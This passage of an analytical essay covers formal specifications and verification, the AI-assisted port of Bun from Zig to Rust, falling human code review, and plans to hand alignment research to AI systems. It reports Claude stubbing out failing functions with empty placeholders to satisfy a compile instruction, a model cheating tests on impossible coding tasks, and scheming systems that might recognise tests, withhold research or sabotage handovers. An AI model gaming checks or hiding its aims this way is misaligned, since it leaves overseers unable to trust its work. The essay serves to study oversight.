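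The biggest gap in the evidence is that it covers only the first weeks after the proofs were released. The complaints about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript were made two to seven weeks after its release, and the Riemann proof had been public for only a few weeks when the Clay Institute said it was considering what to do. By comparison, Hales's referees spent years on a proof whose author could answer their questions.

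## Keeping only specifications and interfaces readable

With Lean, mathematicians need to read only a short statement, however long its proof is. People and machines could divide the work similarly for software and other engineered systems. People would read each component's *specification*, which states what the component must do, and its *interface*, which states how other components can use it. Machines would check that the component's internals meet the specification, so nobody would have to follow them.

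Programmers already work this way much of the time. Someone who calls a library function to compress a file reads the documentation and never opens the function's code. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that each module of a program should hide its design decisions behind an interface, so that people could change one module without understanding the rest. But somebody had understood the code inside each module. Under the newer proposal, nobody has to understand the code, as long as people can read its specification and a check shows that the code meets it.

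### Tests, types and contracts, and proof

How much a specification guarantees depends on how developers enforce it.

| Method | What the machine checks | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Results on chosen inputs | Correct results on those inputs, under the test conditions |
| Types | That the code never mixes up kinds of data | No errors of that kind on any input |
| Contracts checked while running | Conditions before and after each component runs | The program stops instead of passing on a result that breaks a condition |
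| Formal proof | That the code meets its conditions in every case | Correct results on every permitted input, if the proof's assumptions hold |

A *type* is a label such as "whole number" or "list of dates". The compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type. The Rust language also tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, which prevents some common crashes. Type checks cover every run of a program, but usually only for simple properties. A *contract* can state almost any condition that a program can test. If the program tests the condition while running, it shuts down when the condition is violated. Shutting down is better than a silent error in a bank's software, but may be no better in an aeroplane's.

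Formal proof software can establish, before a program runs, that no permitted input will violate the contract. The proof still assumes that the compiler, the hardware and any unverified neighbouring code behave as expected. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and others examined three formally verified systems, each designed to run across several computers, and found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions, mostly about the boundary between verified and unverified components. The bugs show that a verified system isn't necessarily correct, but they also suggest that people can limit their reading to a small part of the system, since that was where the bugs were.

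### A sorting program that returns nothing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This program asks for a sorted list:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that whenever position i comes before position j in the output b, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The line between the braces is the whole program, and it returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so it can't break the rule, and the verifier accepts the program.

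The obvious fixes are not enough. Suppose the input is 2, 1, 2. Each row of this table adds one requirement to those above it.

| Added requirement | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input occurs in the output | 1, 1, 2 |
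| Each number occurs equally often in both | None |

The last requirement takes one line of Dafny:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. With this line, the verifier rejects the empty list, and the three requirements in the middle of the table become unnecessary.

A reader of the original specification had to notice that a line was missing. The existing line is clear, and any correct sorting program satisfies it. Anyone who looked at the code would have seen the problem immediately, so hiding the code removed the best clue. A reader who sees only the specification has to ask what the simplest program that meets it would do.

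The reader also has to look for ways the check can be bypassed. Dafny does not verify methods marked `{:verify false}`. If the contract requires the input to have a negative length, any code passes, because no such input exists.

AI can help with this kind of reading. A developer can ask a model for a wrong program that meets the specification, and a person can easily confirm an answer such as "return an empty list". The successful critiques in Elasky and colleagues' debates likewise gave the judge something small to check. If the model finds no such program, the specification may still have a gap.

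### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is an interested party. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

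The change added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to have read in that time. The old program and Bun's existing test suite served as the specification. The suite's roughly 60,000 tests were written in TypeScript, so they could be used on either version. For each piece of new code, two more copies of Claude looked for differences from the Zig original. Sumner spot-checked their work and read a lot of the code himself.

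The project soon ran into a problem like the empty list. When Sumner told Claude to make all the components compile, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which met the instruction because empty functions compile. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. Users and developers have since found 19 *regressions*, things that worked before the port but not after it, and Sumner reports that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also added a file to a list. Rust deletes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so that version no longer added the file, although the developers' own version still worked. In another, a leftover placeholder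 cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The whole test suite had passed with the placeholder in the code, but some users' projects exceeded the lower limit.

The team later completed 11 rounds of AI security review and ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated input, which led to about 15 fixes. But Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

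The sharpest objection came from Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, who asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code could be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of new code. Part of the answer is that a port only has to behave like the old program, faults included, and that Rust's compiler catches many memory errors that the tests had missed. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler checks less. But Kelley is right that passing the tests proved little about behaviour they didn't cover, and the count of 19 regressions includes only those that somebody noticed.

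Critics also claim that the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. Some edits could be reasonable. For example, one test passed only if Bun gave up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed it by reading the file successfully. But anyone who can edit tests that serve as a specification can make any program pass, so humans need to read changes to those tests even if they don't read the code.

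The port works in practice. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Anthropic's widely used programming assistant. The software company Prisma found the port handled its workload better than the stable Zig release, but wanted the translated code reviewed and reworked in pieces "small enough for a human to reason about". Bun (2026) announced the first stable Rust version on 20 August.

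Maintenance may be a harder test than translation. Shortly before that release, the developer Piirainen counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). In the previous month, an automated account had made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code), while Sumner had made 790. A port also has an unusually complete specification that new software lacks, because almost any question about what the new program should do can be answered by checking the old one.

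### What happened to review when output doubled

Bun's developers chose to rely on tests, but other teams may end up doing so because they run out of time to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Developers submit their work as *pull requests*, sets of changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

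The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment, which He and colleagues count as substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that the starting shares applied then.

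| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

So people commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew about ninefold. Reading time, one of the four parts of the cost, went up but covered a smaller share of the work.

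Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these are short-term measures, which miss defects, incidents and whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. They measured review rather than specifications, so they also can't tell whether better tests or contracts replaced the missing readers. If nothing did, the company gave up legibility without gaining the other ways of checking code that were supposed to replace it.

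Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from AI developers and other organisations with AI work, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review.

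Reviewers also use AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used it to understand changes or guide their review. But those who used AI for review still had problems with review volume, and the interviews suggest that some adopted it because the volume was heavy.

### Can AI write code that comes with a proof?

Bun's specification was its tests, which left gaps that a proof would have closed wherever someone had written down the right requirement. Whether proof is practical depends on how well AI can write it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the largest benchmark has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. For each problem, a model must write a program and prove that it meets a given formal specification. When the benchmark was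 released in September 2025, models solved 27% of the problems in Lean, and its makers reported 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny.

Those scores are old, and current models would probably do much better, since AI systems wrote Lean proofs with millions of lines in the following year. Writing the specification is a separate skill. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that VERINA, another Lean benchmark, tests models on writing the specification as well as the code and the proof. In VERINA's 2025 results, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of the tasks, a lower rate than for correct code.

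If AI keeps getting better at proofs, the cost of producing assurance (E) will fall, and most of the remaining risk will come from specifications that don't describe what people want.

### Guarantees for AI systems that act in the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world. A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

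- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can audit.

For example, an AI system might control a drug pump under the specification that the patient never receives more than 5 milligrams in an hour. The world model describes the motor, the tubing and the flow sensor, and the verifier proves that the controller stays under the limit in every situation the model allows. People don't have to know how the controller decides, but they do have to understand the world model, because if the real sensor can jam and the modelled one can't, the patient can still get an overdose even though the proof is valid.

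The main argument for this approach is that tests can't rule out failures that the testers didn't think of. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and that users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The validity of a proof also doesn't depend on how clever the system is, and neither does the check by Lean's kernel, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the capability gap widens.

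The bridge comparison makes the proposal look somewhat easier than it is. Engineers only needed to model loads and steel, which they could do long before they could write down everything a bridge should do for a city. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification. That is feasible for a pump, but for a system that gives business advice to millions of people, it would require a model of society. Recent progress with machine-checked proofs helps with the verifier, but much less with the specification or the world model.

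### Four objections

*Some properties that matter are impossible to specify.* No formula captures whether a diagnosis was tactful or a research plan worthwhile. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" is hard to formalise in general, and suggest defining it for particular contexts or using several specifications at once. Developers can also specify the part of a job where mistakes are worst and leave the rest to human judgement. A hospital can prove that doses stay within a limit without defining good care, though this protects the patient only from an overdose, not from the wrong drug.

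*The interface leaves out side effects.* A sorting program can return the right list and also send a copy to a stranger. Dafny's `ensures` lines above don't rule this out, nor do they limit how long the program takes. A good solution is to run each component in an environment that blocks access to the network and the disk unless the component's interface lists that permission. Physical effects such as timing are harder to control, and attackers have worked out secret keys from how long a program took to use them.

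Users can also come to depend on behaviour that the interface doesn't specify. The Google engineer Hyrum Wright observed that, once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours. The old version of Bun, for example, silently ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files. The Rust version crashed on it, and the developers had to restore the old behaviour even though nobody had written it into the specification.

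*The specification can grow as long as the code.* In 2009, Gerwin Klein and others verified seL4, the core of an operating system. The code had about 8,700 lines, the most abstract specification about 4,900, and the proofs about 200,000. Reading the specification therefore saved less than half of the lines compared with reading the code, but nearly all of them compared with reading the proofs. It would save even less for software that calculates income tax, because the specification is the tax code. Bun's specification, its 60,000 tests, would take about 500 hours to read at half a minute per test.

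People rarely need to read a whole specification. Bun's tests accumulated over five years, and a reader of the next version needs to read only the new and changed ones. Version 1.4 also adopted 1,517 tests that the developers of Node.js, an older program for the same job, had already written. People can skip this reading only because human experts did the work earlier, which they won't have done for a kind of product that AI invents.

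*AI will write the specifications too.* If the same system writes the specification, the code and the proof, one misreading of the request can appear in all three, and they will still agree with one another. The Lean code that didn't match OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript shows how easily a formal statement can differ from an informal one. A developer can have one model write the specification and another look for wrong programs that satisfy it, then ask people to confirm a few example inputs and outputs. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies to the two models. The examples are a better safeguard, because a person who can't read Dafny can still see that sorting 2, 1, 2 should not return an empty list. For work beyond human experts, however, people may not know the right output.

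### Does the readable part stay small?

Suppose a system has 10 million lines of code, divided into 10,000 components of 1,000 lines each, and each component has a 20-line interface. These figures are invented.

| What a person reads | Lines | Time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| All the code | 10,000,000 | 27,800 hours |
| Every component's interface | 200,000 | 560 hours |
| The specification of the whole system | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |

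Reading every interface is 50 times faster than reading the code, but it still takes twice as long when the system doubles in size. Only the specification of the whole system can stay the same length. People can safely read just that specification if a proof connects it to all the interfaces and code below it, because the verifier then checks that the components fit together. Tests of the whole system can't replace the proof, since they can't cover every way in which 10,000 components might interact. The strength of enforcement therefore affects how fast the reading grows, as well as how much assurance a passed check gives.

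The specification stays short when AI uses its extra ability to do the same job in a cleverer way. Two lines of Dafny are enough to specify a sorting program of five lines or 5,000, whether or not any person could follow the program. The rising-cost view is wrong here if a proof is available that the program meets its specification. But when AI uses its extra ability to do more things, people have more to specify. If a system does ten times as many jobs, and each needs its own page of requirements, the readable part grows tenfold. That part may still be a tiny share of the system and its value, yet take more hours to read than anyone has.

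The world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal probably grows faster than that. A more capable system can affect more of the world, and in less familiar ways, so a model that was complete for its predecessor may omit important effects. Developers can keep the model small by limiting what the system can do, as with the pump. This replaces some of the work of keeping the model readable with lost performance, and the loss grows with the value of what the system could have done without the limit.

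## Whether legibility need last only until AI systems can help with alignment

If specifications keep growing as systems become more capable, people eventually won't have enough time to read them. But only the work of early generations of systems may need to be legible to people. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI system that does *alignment* research, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. If people can check such a system while it is about as capable as they are, it could work out how to oversee the next generation, which could then do the same for its successor.

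As an invented example, suppose that checking one generation's alignment research takes people 1,000 hours, and that the hours double with each later generation. Checking ten generations would take 1,023,000 hours, but checking only the first three would take 7,000. The rising-cost view could therefore be right about how much work legibility takes at high capability, and people might still never have to do that work.

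OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that gave itself four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

### What the argument assumes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the plan at length. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. The argument needs four premises:

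1. Some AI systems will be able to do this research while people can still check it.
2. People with AI assistance can tell good alignment research from bad, and can use that ability to get good research from these systems.
3. The systems will have time to do enough research before somebody builds much more capable ones.
4. The research will solve oversight of the next generation, and each generation will be able to repeat this for its successor.

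The second premise has some intuitive support. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Leike said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they will struggle to use even one written by a human. Carlsmith adds that a safe human-level researcher is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence unaided should expect them to be able to build the researcher.

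However, people usually know more about a colleague than about an AI system. They often have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get the right answer, so they need to look only for honest mistakes. Carlsmith calls relying on this kind of knowledge *process-focused* evaluation, as opposed to judging the output alone. He gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail and consistency are good evidence if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, but a superintelligent suspect could have.

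Process-focused evaluation could also reduce how much people have to read. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train a system on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three. This is like trusting a simulation because of its past record, which is a less reliable guide when conditions change.

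People might still need to check the research after reaching an alignment MVP. Carlsmith distinguishes this milestone from *hand-off*, when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, AI systems could do all the research while people read it and intervened when they found a problem. The argument also covers only the legibility people need for oversight. A mathematician who wanted to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still need an explanation.

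### Alignment research that has no score

Alignment research may be harder to check than other research, which would undermine the second premise. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Measure whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
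| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a system is safe |

He is optimistic about the first two because people have a good record of judging them. He worries about conceptual research because philosophers and forecasters often disagree for decades without a way to settle who is right.

Carlsmith's answer is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the checking of everything else. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of assistance help readers find them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't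 test.

That is plausible for building the system. It is less reassuring for deciding whether to trust the system, because Carlsmith accepts that somebody must still combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk, and that this work is partly conceptual.

### Convincing research that is wrong

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that final judgement. It examines a plan inspired by proposals from Carlsmith, Leike and Josh Clymer. Agent N and human researchers study the next system, Agent N + 1, and estimate the chance that it is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy Agent N + 1, which then helps assess Agent N + 2.

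Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if no agent is scheming to sabotage the research. Developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much the results reveal about the real system and how far the pieces of evidence depend on one another.

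An invented example shows how much the second judgement matters. Suppose a developer has four tests, each of which would miss a scheming system 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all four will miss it once in 10,000 cases. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the system can recognise tests and behave well in all of them. The chance that all four miss it then rises to just over 5%, about 500 times higher. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if every test report were accurate.

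Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. They expect persuasive errors, shared blind spots, arguments that people can't follow, and mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

In most sciences, people can recover from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and later experiments and theory corrected them. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may deploy it before anyone runs the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

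An advocate of the plan can reply that AI researchers should be compared with human researchers, who get tired, follow the same fashions and make mistakes in safety assessments. If AI researchers are at least as competent and trustworthy as the people they replace, handing over the work doesn't increase the risk. This standard is fair, but developers can apply it only if they know how trustworthy the AI researchers are, and the errors that matter most are those that make the AI researchers look more trustworthy than they are.

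Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but do not measure how common undetected errors are. They cite failures in current models that researchers did detect, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of runs on impossible coding tasks.

### A chain of ten handovers

The fourth premise requires every handover to work. Suppose each one has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that ten handovers in a row all succeed is

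0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a 95% chance that all ten handovers succeed, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|
| Each fails 5% of the time, independently, with no correction | 60% |
| The same, but people or AI systems catch and repair half the failures in time | 78% |
| Each fails 5% of the time, but one shared cause makes all of them fail or none | 95% |
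| The first fails 5% of the time, and the failure rate halves at each step | 90% |
| The first fails 5% of the time, and the failure rate grows by a fifth at each step | 24% |

The last two rows correspond to the keeping-pace and rising-cost views. If each generation of alignment researchers improves oversight faster than the next generation outgrows it, the later handovers add very little risk. If oversight gets worse as systems improve, most of the risk comes in the later handovers, after people have stopped following the work.

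Correlated errors among the tests for a single handover make the developer overconfident, and the handover's real reliability can be well below 95%. But correlated errors across handovers raise the chance that all ten succeed, if the reliability of each stays the same, because the handovers are more likely to succeed or fail together.

People are also less likely to fix a problem after a bad handover than before it. A trustworthy Agent 4 may help people find its mistakes, but a scheming one has a reason to hide the problem, and it will help assess Agent 5. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that each assessment must also estimate whether people and AI systems can judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it. Even if a handover produces a well-behaved system, the chain of handovers can therefore still fail if nobody can evaluate what that system discovers.

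### A short or missing window

Even if people can check a near-human AI researcher, they may have little time to use it, because the abilities that speed up alignment research also speed up the development of more capable systems. Carlsmith considers this lack of time an extremely serious problem and offers no clever solution. Developers would have to slow down enough to do the alignment research.

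Faster AI labour helps only partly. If automated researchers work ten times as fast as people, they can do five years of research in six months. Human reviewers still have only six months to read it, so they must read ten times as much per month. They can read a sample instead, but a sample can easily miss the one assumption on which everything else depends.

AI abilities are also uneven, so a system may run experiments better than any person long before it can judge which ones to run. Carlsmith worries that developers will train systems on tasks with clear scores until the systems' general ability carries over to conceptual research. That could require systems much more capable, and more dangerous, than a human-level researcher would need to be. By the time they were useful for the hardest parts of alignment, people might be unable to check their work.

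Carlsmith replies that AI capable of taking control from people would probably also be capable of top human-level alignment research. An AI system that escaped human control would eventually have to solve alignment itself, to make sure its successors shared its goals. This suggests that the ability will exist before a disaster, but it doesn't show that people will be able to get honest research from the system, since a scheming AI could withhold its best ideas or sabotage the ones it shares. Carlsmith hopes that developers can prevent or detect scheming, and he finds it frightening to rely on research from scheming systems.

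### Automated researchers on ten measurable failures

The best evidence for the plan so far comes from tasks with clear scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to harmful requests, and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). Five agents at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results.

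For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Averaged over the tests for each failure, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a score). All ten methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

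The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven failures for which people also submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check for side effects was also loose: scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance.

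To keep methods legible, the project required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before training a model. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the results. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. But the main results measure how the trained models behaved, not whether people understood the methods. The agents produced 1,601 of these papers, which would take about 800 hours to read at half an hour each. An AI rater judged that the methods became more complex during every run, although complex methods scored no better than simpler ones from the same stage.

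Another part of the work resembles a single handover. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is encouraging for the fourth premise, but the two models were only two points apart on a general index of capability, 156 against 158. Sonnet 5 was also optimising its score on the audit, so the 65% could overstate the improvement in behaviour that the audit doesn't cover. Sonnet 5 only had to raise that score, whereas Agent N in the plan would also have to help decide whether its successor was safe, which is the part that Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous.

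### The same model without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research that could not be scored automatically. The agents were given the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model faces unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

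Both rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, and presented the failures as general findings. One reviewer called this "proof by example". When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

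These results challenge the assumption that work is easy to read when its author is near human level. The agents were well below expert level as researchers, yet their first submissions were so hard to follow that Kirgis and colleagues asked for more accessible versions. Reviewers still found the rewritten papers dense and unclear. The papers were hard to read because the agents didn't distinguish what mattered from what didn't, not because they used strange superhuman concepts.

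The human reviewers could nevertheless tell, with confidence, that the work was bad. This supports the second premise, although their judgement drew on the months each had spent on the question before seeing the agent's paper. AI reviewers found many of the same problems, but gave minor faults as much prominence as fatal ones. Neither agent wrote a good paper, so the AI reviewers' low scores don't show whether they would have recognised one.

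Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results fits Carlsmith's distinction, because the same model did well when it could keep improving a numerical score and poorly when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

Developers' own reports don't resolve this. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Time saved measures labour, and a developer could save many weeks on tasks with clear scores while humans still made all the judgements needed for a handover, or while nobody made those judgements carefully.

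### How to tell whether the window is closing

Developers could find out by tracking whether each new generation of systems does useful alignment research and whether people can still check that research. They could measure usefulness as Kirgis and colleagues did, with unpublished questions and the original authors as judges. To measure how well people can check the research, they could plant serious errors in it and count how many the readers find, as Carlsmith suggests for conceptual work. The readers should be specialists with the best available AI tools and a fixed number of hours.

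Here is how the results might look over four generations, with invented numbers:

| Generation | Research that the original authors accept | Planted errors that specialists catch in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 85% | 40% |

The third generation would be the time to do as much alignment research as possible, and the drop in the last column would be a sign that the fourth should be delayed. If specialists could restore the catch rate by spending 80 hours instead of 40, people could still check the work, but checking would take twice as long. If more time and better tools made no difference, people would have reached the limit of what they could oversee directly.

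Tests with planted errors probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because they include only errors that people can imagine. Researchers should therefore also record real errors that reviewers missed and somebody found later. They should report catch rates for conceptual research separately, since a high rate on experiments could hide a low one on safety assessments. For conceptual work, the catch rate could fall before the original authors accept any of the research, and then AI would never be both useful and checkable at the same time.
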